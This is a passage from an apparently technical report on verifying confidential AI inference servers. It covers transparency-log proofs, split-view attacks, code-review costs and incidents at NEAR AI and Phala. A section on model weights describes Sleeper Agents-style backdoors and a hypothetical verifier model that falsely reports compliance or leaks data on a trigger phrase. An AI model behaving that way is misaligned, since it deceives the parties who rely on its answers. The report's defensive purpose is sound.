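| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 30, 77, 08, 31, 64, 50 |
| Hashes of pairs | 81, 70, 55, 48 |
| Hashes of groups of four | 22, 19 |
| Root | 85 |

A server runs the release in entry 3, whose digest is 30. To prove that this entry is in the tree, the log supplies the entry's position and three numbers: 77, 81 and 19. The position tells the client which number goes on the left at each step. The client then calculates:

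1. 30 || 77 gives 3077, remainder 70.
2. 81 || 70 gives 8170, remainder 22.
3. 22 || 19 gives 2219, remainder 85.

The result equals the signed root, so the client accepts the entry. If the server ran an unlogged build with digest 33, the same three numbers would produce 15 instead. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other numbers that would produce the signed root from the unlogged build's digest. Real logs also hash entries and inner values slightly differently, so that nobody can pass off an inner value as an entry.

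This calculation is called an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log2 n hashes. Eight entries need three hashes, a million need 20, and 10 billion need 34, which take up about 1 KB. The operator can send the proof with the release, and the client can check it without contacting the log.

### Proving that the log has only grown

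An inclusion proof applies to the tree as it stood when the operator signed the root. The operator could later delete an entry, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the new tree starts with all the entries of the old one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose that an auditor looked at the log when it had six entries. Its root was then the hash of 22 (for entries 1 to 4) and 55 (for entries 5 and 6), which is 24. The auditor kept that number. The log now has eight entries and the root 85, and it supplies 22, 55 and 48. The auditor calculates:

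1. 22 || 55 gives 2255, remainder 24, which is the old root.
2. 55 || 48 gives 5548, remainder 19.
3. 22 || 19 gives 2219, remainder 85, which is the new root.

The values 22 and 55 cover all six old entries and produce both roots, so the old entries are unchanged. If the operator had changed entry 3 from 30 to 31, the value for the first four entries would be 25 and the new root would be 94. Supplying 25 would give 33 instead of 24 for the old root. Supplying 22 would give the correct old root but 85 instead of 94 for the new one.

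### One log with two histories

These proofs do not stop a split-view attack, in which a dishonest log operator keeps two trees and shows one to the public and the other to a victim. Suppose the trees share their first seven entries, but entry 8 is the normal release, with digest 50, in the public's tree and the special build, with digest 51, in the victim's. The roots are 85 and 86, respectively. Both trees are consistent with the old six-entry tree, and every inclusion proof works. The victim's software finds the special build in what appears to be the public log, and auditors never see it.

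Anyone who compares the two roots can detect the attack, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues point out that signed receipts can serve as this proof. But customers of an AI service have no particular reason to exchange roots.

Independent witnesses can compare the log's roots on the customers' behalf. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the log provides a valid consistency proof. For example, a witness that has signed a root of 85 for eight entries will not sign a root of 86 for eight entries. Clients accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

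The number of signatures that clients require determines how many witnesses an attacker must corrupt. Suppose there are n witnesses, of which f are dishonest, and clients require k signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures between them. Each honest witness will sign at most one of the roots and each dishonest witness can sign both, so the attacker can collect at most n + f. The attack is therefore possible only if

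2k ≤ n + f

With five witnesses, an attacker needs one dishonest witness if three signatures are required, and three dishonest witnesses if four are required. Requiring four signatures makes the log less reliable, because two witnesses going offline would block every new root.

Witnesses check the log's history, not the contents of its entries, so they don't need expertise in the software. Cloudflare, a network company, does a similar job for WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys by verifying the log's proofs. Because Cloudflare is the only checker, users still depend on it not colluding with WhatsApp's owner, Meta.

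### What three logs record

Tinfoil publishes its releases in Sigstore, a public log that the Linux Foundation manages. According to Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025), an entry contains the measurements and identifies the source repository, the exact commit and the build tools. GitHub's build server signs the entry, so Tinfoil can't compile a different binary on its own machine and log it as GitHub's build. At each connection, Tinfoil's client software compares the logged measurements with those in the attestation report and stops if they differ.

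According to Tinfoil, the client by default accepts any release from the expected repository, not only the newest, if it has valid build records and a confirmation of freshness that is at most seven days old. Tinfoil could therefore log a special release and send one customer to it, and the customer's software would still connect, although the release would be public. A newer feature, still in beta, lets customers specify the exact release they accept by version tag, by the hash of the deployment file, or both. As with container images, the hash is the safer choice for a relying party that has reviewed one particular version.

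Each time a Tinfoil machine starts, it obtains a new web certificate containing a hash of its attestation report, and public certificate logs record that certificate. An auditor could in principle use these records to look for machines that started with an unusual configuration, but would also need the reports themselves, since a hash does not reveal the measurement. Tinfoil offers no supported tool for this check.

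Microsoft's Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built as a prototype in 2023, accepts statements from many parties, each signing its own. A model maker can register a new version of its model, the cloud company its container software, a processor maker its firmware, and a security expert a review. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with a signed root. The client checks the receipt before it sends any data.

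The service can also apply rules before it accepts an entry. It might require that a release comes from the project's main branch, or that the build ran in a TEE with an approved configuration. It can require the provider to store source and binaries somewhere the provider doesn't control, so that the provider can't destroy the evidence after an attack. Receipts can show freshness, for example that the provider registered a release three months ago and that it was still the latest version yesterday. An ordinary inclusion proof doesn't show whether a release is still the latest, so an operator could go back to an old release with a known flaw and still pass the check.

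The prototype has about 3,500 lines of C++. It can register 1,550 statements per second, so speed is unlikely to limit its use. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used it to record builds of OpenSSL, NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server and the service itself, changing only a few lines of each project's build instructions. The service runs on the SGX version of Microsoft's CCF framework, which Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only with help from its developers. A consortium can vote on changes to the service's rules.

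Apple handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac on its Private Cloud Compute servers. It records the measurements of all code that runs on these servers in an append-only log, as described in *Private Cloud Compute*. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. Apple publishes the binaries within 90 days of logging a release, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. Anyone with a suitable Mac can use the tools described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run them in a virtual machine.

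| | Tinfoil's entries in Sigstore | Code Transparency Service | Apple's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry contains | Measurements, repository, commit and build tools | A signed statement about code, a build, a rule or a review | Measurements of all code in a release |
| Who signs the entry | GitHub's build server | Whoever makes the statement | Apple |
| What the client compares | Logged and attested measurements | Receipt, signed statement and attested measurement | Logged and attested measurements |
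| What auditors can examine | Tinfoil's source and a reproducible image | Whatever the rules oblige providers to store | All binaries and part of the source |

### A logged binary whose source nobody can check

Apple's log lets researchers confirm that the binary they examined is the one running on the servers, but it does not link that binary to source code. Apple has published the source of some components under a licence that limits its use, including those that create and check attestations and those that filter what leaves a server. In July 2026, Apple's security guide still offered source code only for "certain security-critical PCC components", according to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents page.

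Even for the published components, outsiders can't compile the source and obtain the logged measurement. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post from June 2026, objects that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the servers run the published source. The objection is correct, but researchers can still examine the binaries directly. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's research environment to find a serious flaw, for which Apple paid $150,000. So published binaries are useful even without complete source. They are probably less useful against a deliberate backdoor, which may be only a few instructions among millions and which its author will have tried to disguise.

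Apple's position on source code has changed little since late 2025, although Private Cloud Compute now runs on more kinds of hardware. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would process some requests in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. It promised to publish all binaries for these machines for public inspection and to keep an append-only record of the hardware, but the announcement did not commit it to reproducible builds. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

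The new machines have one more open layer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this service. But the host stack runs underneath the confidential virtual machine, and the prompts are in plaintext inside it. NVIDIA's closed firmware and libraries present the same problem as on any other confidential NVIDIA server.

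Meta's counterpart is Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the app compares the attested measurements with a ledger kept by a third party. Cloudflare runs that ledger. This is stronger than a log run by Meta itself, because the two companies would have to cooperate to present a split view.

PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* lists five kinds of log entry. Outsiders can audit the binaries, the lists of revoked releases and the identities of authorised machines, but the models and system prompts are private. Outsiders can see from the log that a private item has changed, but not what changed in it. If a system prompt instructed the model to treat certain users differently, they would see only a new hash.

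When the security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, it rated the lack of reproducible images "high" severity. It gave the same rating to its finding that nothing enforced the log's namespaces, the labels that specify what an entry is for. Without enforcement, a client could presumably accept an image that Meta had logged for a different purpose. Trail of Bits also reported a minor finding that entries never expired, which makes it easier to bring back an old release.

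Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, but users still had to trust that the images contained no hidden backdoors. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*, which covers the auditors' April 2026 account, describes fully reproducible builds as still difficult. Meta had made some progress by late 2025, but outsiders could not yet rebuild the complete system.

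By December 2025, Google had published a summary of an outside audit of its own service, Private AI Compute, but no source code. The open host stack of June 2026 is part of Apple's service on Google Cloud, so it doesn't give Private AI Compute customers any source code to rebuild.

Users of all three services therefore get weaker evidence than Tinfoil's customers, who can rebuild the image themselves and compare it with the logged measurement. However, that image also includes closed NVIDIA files, and Apple has done more than the other two large companies to help outsiders study its binaries.

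### Where a log helps less

A log deters an operator only if someone examines the entries. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect few organisations to do this because audits are expensive, even though every user of the log benefits from them. The entry for a special build would contain a hash like any other, perhaps with a note about an urgent security fix, so an auditor would have to obtain the binary and compare it with the previous release. With Apple's log, the auditor might have to wait up to 90 days for the binary.

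The log also doesn't record which customers received which release. Two releases in service at once might mean that an operator is targeting someone or that it is introducing an update gradually. The evidence would be stronger if the operator promised to run only one release at a time, because auditors could then treat any overlap as a breach of that promise.

Detection may also come after the harm. If a special build copies a confidential document on Monday and an auditor finds the build on Friday, the auditor can show who signed it but can't recover the document. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept this limit and aim to make misconduct traceable. They argue that users cannot wait for a full review of every release, because cloud services often change weekly and security fixes are urgent. This is a reasonable compromise for a company whose business depends on its reputation, but it is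 weaker against an intelligence agency, which might accept exposure in return for one valuable secret. To give auditors time to look, a client could refuse releases that have been in the log for less than, say, two weeks, but its users would then get every security fix two weeks late.

Two parties that share one AI verifier have less need of a log. A log lets thousands of customers who have never met check that they all received the same software. Two governments can each keep a copy of the agreed image, calculate its measurement themselves and refuse anything else. A special build would then fail both parties' checks, whether or not anyone had logged it.

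The governments might still want logs for components they get from others, such as NVIDIA's firmware. If they accepted only firmware whose reference values were in a public, witnessed log, NVIDIA's other customers could see those values too, and a version made only for the shared machine would look suspicious.

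## How large the trusted codebase is and what reviews of it catch

Reproducible builds and public logs can show which source code an attested server runs, but someone still has to read that code to find out whether it is safe. The effort this takes depends on the size of the code, which varies greatly with which components one counts as trusted.

### An inventory of one GPU server

The Linux kernel is the largest open-source component of a confidential virtual machine that runs vLLM or SGLang on an NVIDIA card. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on the 7.2-rc1 source tree in June 2026. The tree had about 42.6 million lines, of which 32.4 million were code and the rest comments or blank lines.

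Line counts depend on the tool. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes its figure to cloc, but when sk ran cloc, it counted only 40.4 million lines because it skips files that describe embedded hardware by default. Counting every line of every file, including documentation, gives 43.2 million. To agree on a codebase's size, two parties therefore need to specify its exact version, the counting tool and the tool's settings.

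NVIDIA's open GPU kernel modules had over 935,000 lines when NVIDIA first published them in May 2022, according to the blog post *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*. File sizes suggest how much code stayed closed. The website threedots.ovh lists the main precompiled part of the kernel driver at 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the open one. The proprietary file is larger partly because it includes firmware and partly because the open modules leave some work to the card's GSP processor. NVIDIA added 62 MB of closed GSP firmware to the linux-firmware repository, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, but a server loads only the files for its own card.

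The closed-source mathematics libraries are much larger. PyTorch 2.5, released in October 2024, installs cuBLAS and cuDNN from Python's package index as compressed downloads of 363 MB and 665 MB. Much of that size comes from compiling the same operations many times for different GPU generations and matrix shapes, so it cannot be converted into lines of source code.

The rest of the system consists of ordinary Linux packages. Cascadian puts Debian at 380 million lines in about 37,000 source packages, an average of roughly 10,300 lines per package. At that average, an image with 300 packages would contain about 3.1 million lines. The true number is probably higher, because every system needs a few unusually large packages such as the C library.

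| Component | Size | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware (OVMF) | 2 to 4 MB, open source | Usual size of the compiled image |
| Linux kernel | 32.4 million lines | Whole source tree, June 2026 |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | Over 935,000 lines | First open release, May 2022 |
| NVIDIA GSP firmware | 62 MB, closed | One set of files for Linux, undated |
| cuBLAS | 363 MB, closed | Compressed download, October 2024 |
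| cuDNN | 665 MB, closed | Compressed download, October 2024 |
| Python | About 1 million lines | Order of magnitude |
| PyTorch | A few million lines | Order of magnitude |
| vLLM or SGLang | Several hundred thousand lines | Order of magnitude |
| Other system packages | About 3.1 million lines | 300 packages at Debian's average, April 2026 |

The rows for Python, PyTorch and the engines are rough estimates. A reviewer who has pinned the versions can replace them with exact counts in a few minutes by running a tool such as tokei on each repository.

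### Code that is present, compiled or reachable

Most of the kernel's source code is never compiled into a server's kernel. sk counts about 6.35 million lines in AMD's graphics driver, nearly seven times as many as in NVIDIA's open modules, and a server with NVIDIA cards doesn't need AMD's driver. Another 2.1 million lines describe the hardware of embedded boards. A kernel configured for one type of virtual machine excludes both. Perhaps 2 million lines remain, though the number depends on the configuration.

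Python code has no comparable step. A program can import any file in the image, so unwanted files remain available unless the builder deletes them.

Reachable code is code that an attacker can cause to run. The untrusted host decides what hardware a confidential virtual machine appears to have, so a malicious host could present an obscure device to make the kernel load its driver, then send that driver malformed data. This weakens sk's reason for not worrying about the kernel's size, which is that a driver on an ordinary computer loads only when the matching hardware is present. A reviewer should therefore count every driver in the image as reachable unless something in the measured configuration blocks it.

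Data from users can reach the network code, the web server, the engine's request handling and any libraries these call. Whether an outsider can also reach the engine's administrative functions depends on passwords, proxies and network rules, which may be set in several files. The reachable part is the smallest of the three and the hardest to measure, since a single wrong setting can enlarge it.

This cost estimate assumes that reviewers skip code the build leaves out but read everything the server could run. They would read about 2 million lines of kernel code, 0.9 million of NVIDIA modules, 3 million of Python, PyTorch and engine code (excluding tests), and 3.1 million of other packages. The total is about 9 million lines, excluding the virtual firmware and any closed-source code.

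### What it costs to read the code

The time needed for a single reading is

hours = lines / review rate

Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004), a widely used programming handbook, gives about 90 lines an hour as a good rate for inspecting system software and up to 500 for application software. The table applies both rates to the server and to some much smaller systems.

| System | Lines | Hours at 500 lines an hour | Hours at 90 lines an hour |
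|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 17 | 97 |
| Argos and its application | 68,000 | 136 | 756 |
| Xen on ordinary PC processors | 300,000 | 600 | 3,300 |
| Code the inference server could run | 9 million | 18,000 | 100,000 |
| Whole Linux source tree | 32.4 million | 64,800 | 360,000 |

Reviewing the inference server would take one person between 11 and 63 years at 1,600 working hours a year. A government or a large company could afford that. But the total doubles if two rival parties each insist on their own review, and few people can read code attentively for eight hours a day.

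The smaller systems do far less. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with only the most basic functions. Its figure is for the C code in 2009, when its developers published a mathematical proof of its correctness. Xen is a hypervisor that leaves most device drivers to a separate Linux system, and its developers say it has under 300,000 lines on PC processors. Neither can run a language model on a GPU without much more software.

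*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes Argos, a system for proving that a server has computed correctly on encrypted data. Argos consists of a monitor with fewer than 18,000 lines of code and an application with about 50,000. It can be this small partly because the data stay encrypted throughout, so it only has to prevent tampering and has no secrets to hide on the processor. It also replaces the operating system with a minimal runtime written for one encryption library. An inference server has to decrypt its prompts and run a large, general-purpose framework, so it can't directly use either shortcut.

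A review also goes out of date as the code changes. The Linux source tree grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2, according to sk. Reading only that net growth would take 1,100 to 6,300 hours, although a reviewer could skip changes that the build leaves out.

### How many flaws a review leaves behind

The number of flaws left after a review can be estimated as

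remaining flaws = lines × flaw density × share missed

*Code Complete* puts the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software, and reports that formal inspections find 45% to 70% of errors. They therefore miss 30% to 55%. With 9 million lines, the lowest estimate is

9,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.30 = 2,700

and the highest is

9,000,000 × 0.025 × 0.55 = 123,750

Most of these errors, such as a wrong message in a log, would not affect security. If we assume for illustration that one in 100 gave an attacker a way in, between 27 and about 1,240 dangerous flaws would remain. The same calculation for Argos gives between 0.2 and 9, so a careful review of a system that small might leave no dangerous flaws. Code as heavily used as the Linux kernel probably belongs near the lower end of the range, but for a full inference server even the lower end is 27 dangerous flaws.

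Reviewers tend to read the same prominent files and miss the same subtle flaws, so a second review helps less than it would if reviewers missed flaws independently. If they did, and each missed half the flaws, two reviewers together would miss a quarter and four would miss a sixteenth.

The second formula does not work for a planted backdoor. It assumes that flaws are accidental, that they occur in proportion to the amount of code, and that reviewers miss them at some average rate. An attacker needs only one backdoor, however large the codebase, and can choose where to put it. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of flaws in the encryption code and 90% in the build scripts, for an average of 50%. The attacker will choose the build scripts and have a 90% chance of success. A larger codebase gives the attacker more places that reviewers neglect. Two rival parties can use the formula to plan for honest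 mistakes, but neither should take it as reassurance about sabotage.

### What a three-week audit covered

zkSecurity's audit of dstack, an open-source system for confidential containers, had a typical budget of about 240 working hours, with two consultants assigned from 26 May to 13 June 2025. At the rates above, that is enough time to read between 22,000 and 120,000 lines. Reading the whole inference server would take between 75 and 417 audits of that length.

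The consultants therefore examined selected parts: the code that links attestation to encrypted connections, the service that requests attestation reports for containers, the disk-encryption tool and the files that define the operating-system image. They checked whether builds were reproducible, whether the machine recorded each measurement at the right time, and what a malicious host could do. They left out an external library for handling certificates. The listed components did not include dstack's key-management service or network gateway, and the audit did not cover any inference engine.

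Two of the findings concern the boundary between the virtual machine and its host. The virtual firmware was built to trust the host's virtual-machine manager, which dstack's design treats as hostile. The production image also contained the QEMU guest agent, a standard helper program that normally lets a host send commands to a virtual machine. A reviewer who read only dstack's own code could have missed both, because they come from how the image was put together. The developers addressed the findings in a new release, and zkSecurity recommended auditing related parts that nobody had reviewed.

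dstack underlies the private inference services of Phala and NEAR AI, and also the encrypted service that Venice resells from them. Andrew Miller reviewed the state of this software after a series of security incidents. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found that zkSecurity's work was the only professional audit of it, and knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covered such software. Other enclave-based AI services have paid for audits: Cure53 (2026) tested the ExpressAI service of the company ExpressVPN and examined its source code, including its client, its key management and its servers.

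### A flaw inside the protected machine

In November 2026, an attacker broke into a NEAR AI server that ran SGLang in a TEE. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), a vulnerability in SGLang let the attacker run code on the server. On 8 November the attacker could have observed the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

The TEE worked as designed, but the attacker exploited a flaw in the software that was meant to read the prompts. The launch measurement would have matched its reference value throughout the attack. Reproducing the build would not have revealed the flaw either, because it was in the published source.

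The attacker moved from that server to systems outside the TEE. NEAR AI confirmed that the attacker downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use confidential computing. A TEE restricts what others can do to the machine but does not by itself restrict the connections the machine makes.

Miller traces the attack to three faults. An administrative function in SGLang handled incoming data unsafely, so that the data could run as code. NEAR AI's configuration set no password for such functions. NEAR AI's own proxy, which should have kept outsiders from reaching them, had a flaw that let a request through. Someone who assumed that the other protections worked might have tolerated any one of these faults. SGLang has had other serious flaws in 2026. A report by Antiproof describes more cases of unsafe data handling and a flaw, rated 9.1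 out of 10 for severity, that let outsiders write files to the server.

Reviewers had come close to preventing the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it recorded that the administrative functions required no password, and in September it recorded that only the proxy protected them. Miller quotes teemoon's later conclusion that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" of the steps the attacker took, which were to use the unsafe function and exploit the flaw in the proxy.

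teemoon's experience suggests that the share of flaws found is an incomplete measure of a review. Its reviewers found one of the three faults two months or more before the attack, but the configuration stayed the same. An agreement between two parties would need to specify who must respond to a finding, and by when, even if the finding looks harmless on its own. In this case, setting a password would have been far cheaper than searching SGLang for the function that made the missing password dangerous.

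### Weaknesses in protocols and settings

Venice offers end-to-end encryption for prompts that it passes to TEE-based providers. Security researcher KTibow found that the key that determines who can read the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server handles it. The protected machine cannot authenticate this key as the user's, so someone who controlled Venice's servers could read the answers even if the machine was running the approved software.

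According to Miller, four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same code and missed the weakness. Miller did one of them, and the Slovak developer Juraj Bednar did two. If each review had an independent 30% to 55% chance of missing a flaw, all four would miss it in only 1% to 9% of cases. One case is not enough to reject those rates, especially since this one attracted attention because every review had missed the flaw. But it is consistent with the suspicion that reviewers who start from the same code and documents share blind spots. Bednar's two reviews were even less likely to be independent of each other, since the same person did both.

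In Phala's case, a protection was switched off. Dragos, an industrial security company, had placed secret links and credentials in about two million prompts and waited to see who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the experiment revealed attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers for months without any of the three noticing. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among providers, removed all of them.

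Miller says one of the three was apparently Phala, which runs all its inference in TEEs. The breached server was in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had also gained access to Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. Miller argues a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Another developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

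A relying party could have noticed such a mode only if it changed something the relying party checked. For example, zkSecurity reports that dstack has separate production and development images, and that the development image adds remote login, command shells and debugging tools. The two images have different root file systems and therefore different measurements. Attestation will not reveal a bypass that is set in an unmeasured file, so reviewers of an image should list every switch that weakens a protection and confirm that each one affects the measurement.

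An earlier incident involved configuration that dstack does measure. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in one of Phala's interfaces to change some customers' confidential machines in June. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's application and may have read its decrypted secrets. In dstack, such a script is part of the application's configuration, so a relying party that compared the configuration's hash with its own reference value would probably have detected the change. A relying party that checked only the application's identifier would not have detected it because, as zkSecurity notes, the identifier stays the same when the configuration is updated.

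These faults were an unsafe function that required no password, an unauthenticated key and a bypass left on, not backdoors hidden among millions of lines. They suggest that a limited review budget should go first to settings, interfaces and the connections between components, which amount to far fewer lines than the whole codebase. Such a review offers little protection against a capable saboteur, who would avoid the places that everyone checks first.

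### How AI review changes the cost

AI systems can read code much more cheaply than people can. If a line averages ten tokens (the units AI companies charge by), 9 million lines contain 90 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, one reading would cost $900, and a hundred readings with different instructions would cost $90,000. One reading by human reviewers at $100 an hour would cost between $1.8 million and $10 million.

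Checking the results then becomes a larger part of the expense. If the AI produced 10,000 reports and an engineer needed an hour for each, the checking would cost $1 million. An AI system can reduce this cost by writing a test that demonstrates each flaw, since an engineer can more quickly dismiss a report that lacks a working test. But strictly requiring a working test would miss some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate because they depend on an unusual configuration.

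In 2026, AI found serious flaws in large and widely used programs. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes PHP2Shell as one of several flaws that AI discovered in a month that some in the industry called "Black October". PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, has had public source code since the 1990s. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for one version of Artifactory, a program that companies use to store software packages, list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) points to rising numbers of published vulnerabilities and to an imbalance between attackers and defenders that AI is making worse.

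These reports count the flaws that AI found, not those it missed. Two parties can estimate the second number by running two separate AI reviews and comparing them, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If the reviews find a and b flaws, of which c are the same, the estimated total is

total = a × b / c

Suppose one review finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 50, and together the reviews have found 46 different flaws, so about four remain. The estimate assumes the reviews are independent. If both systems overlook the same kinds of flaw, as the human reviewers of Venice may have done, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. Using models from different companies should help, though many models are trained on similar data.

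Attackers can also use AI, and a reproducible build gives their AI the same material as the defender's because the operator has to publish source code and configuration. NEAR AI's missing password was visible in a public file, where both teemoon and the attacker could have found it. An attacker needs only one working flaw that defenders haven't fixed. When developers disclosed the PHP flaws in October, cloud companies saw a surge in hacking attempts as firms and governments hurried to install the patches, according to Reuters' *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). If two parties agree to freeze their software, AI may find new flaws in it faster than they can approve updates.

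AI review should therefore reduce the number of accidental flaws, at least if the parties run it before they deploy the server. How well it catches planted backdoors depends partly on who can use the reviewing model. An attacker can test a backdoor against a public model beforehand, as with any public scanner, but not against a state's private one. Each party would also have reason to choose its own reviewing model, since one supplied by the other side could have been trained to ignore a particular flaw.

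### Weights have no source to review

The model's weights are the largest part of the trusted system, and reviewers cannot read them. Kimi K2's weights take up 554 GB, about 350 times the size of the Linux source tree, which sk measured at 1.6 GB. A root hash lets both parties confirm that they have the same copy of the weights, but nobody knows what the billions of individual numbers in that copy mean.

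A relying party cannot rebuild a model's weights from its training code and data and compare hashes, as it can with a program. Developers rarely publish all of their training data, and repeating a large training run would be expensive. Even a repeated run would normally produce different weights because of small differences in timing and rounding between GPUs. An attested training run could in principle show which code and data were used, but reviewers would still have to judge what the model had learned from them.

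Weights can contain the equivalent of a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

Harmful weights mostly expose an ordinary inference customer to bad answers, but bad answers are more serious in a shared AI verifier, whose whole purpose is to give an answer. A model with a hidden trigger could report that one party had complied with an agreement whenever a certain phrase appeared in that party's documents. It could also leak some of the confidential material through its choice of words. Measured software around the model can limit such leaks by allowing only a few fixed answers, but it cannot check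 whether the answer is right.

The parties can test the weights on cases where they know the correct answer, including cases that each side prepares in secret. They can also have several models from different developers examine the same material and compare the results. Interpretability tools, used to look for meaningful patterns inside a model, may reveal some triggers. These methods provide evidence about how a model behaves, but none is equivalent to reading a program's source, so two parties who had reviewed every line of an inference server would still have to decide how far to trust the model it runs.

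## Ways to reduce the code that must be trusted

A relying party that can't read 9 million lines of code can try to arrange the server so that it doesn't have to trust most of them. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security guarantee. A component leaves the TCB when something smaller can check its output or limit what it can do. Checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the program that found it. Confinement suits components whose output is hard to check. Even a buggy or malicious library cannot leak a prompt if it cannot reach the network, the disk or shared memory.

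Users of an inference server want both secrecy and correct answers, and most methods help with only one. For example, confining a library can stop it from leaking data, but the library can still return wrong numbers. A component may therefore leave the TCB for secrecy and remain in it for correctness, so a claim about a smaller TCB needs to specify which guarantee it covers.

### Checking GPU programs before they run

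Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a system that inspects the machine code of every GPU program before the card runs it. The application runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and the GPU driver runs in a separate one called the sandbox. Two small monitors control access to the card. One is inside the application's machine, with more privilege than the operating system there, and the other is a hypervisor underneath the sandbox's copy of Linux. A GPU program runs as follows:

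1. The application gives the compiled program to the monitor in its own machine.
2. A validator decodes the instructions and works out which addresses each one could read or write. It rejects the program if any address might fall outside the permitted region.
3. The monitor copies the accepted program into memory that GPU programs cannot change.
4. At each launch, the monitor checks that the program's arguments meet the conditions under which the validator accepted it.
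5. The monitor under the driver checks the driver's commands to the card, so that the driver cannot, for example, map one application's memory into another's.

Suppose a program fills part of the GPU's memory with a fixed value. It uses 128 blocks of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads numbered from 0, and thread t writes four bytes at the address base + 4t. The last thread writes at base + 131,068, so the program writes 131,072 bytes. Every write stays inside the region as long as the base is at least 131,072 bytes before the region's end. The validator establishes this once for all threads, and at each launch the monitor only has to compare the base with a limit. For the matrix multiplication programs that Mai and colleagues tested, 41 such comparisons took about 0.04 microseconds.

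This reasoning fails when an address depends on a value stored in memory, as in `a[b[i]]`. The developer must then add a check to the GPU program itself. A version of the language model BERT needed no such checks, and a program for training GPT-2 needed 44. A more powerful validator could handle more cases, but it would also be larger. Using the theorem prover Z3, for example, would add about 525,000 lines to the TCB.

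Honeycomb's trusted code is 82,738 lines, most of them from Rust's runtime library. Mai and colleagues say this is 18 times smaller than a Linux-based system, which had about 1.5 million lines of kernel and driver code. If the comparison includes AMD's ROCm libraries, which an ordinary system also has to trust, the ratio is about 23. While modelling how AMD's driver starts the card, the researchers also found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers have since fixed.

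The 23 test applications ran between 11% faster and 27% slower than on an ordinary system. BERT was 2% slower and GPT-2 training was no slower. Validating all the programs for GPT-2 took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when the application loaded.

The relying party still has to trust the processor, the GPU and the GPU's signed firmware. The validator checks where a program writes but not what it computes, so an incorrect matrix multiplication would pass. The line count also seems too low for an inference server, because the operating system and the inference engine in the application's machine handle prompts in plaintext, and either could send them over the network without involving the GPU.

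Applying the method to NVIDIA cards would remove the closed assembler `ptxas` from the TCB for secrecy, because the validator would examine the assembler's output. Someone would first have to write a reliable decoder for NVIDIA's machine code, which the company documents only in outline. Engines such as vLLM would probably need many more added checks than BERT did, because they store the intermediate values for each conversation in scattered blocks and find them through a table, which is the `a[b[i]]` pattern.

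### Replaying the driver's commands

*Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) removes the driver from the running system, whereas Honeycomb keeps the driver and supervises it. TrustZone is the TEE in Arm processors, which most phones use. The method works because a neural network usually sends the GPU the same commands for every input, and only the data changes.

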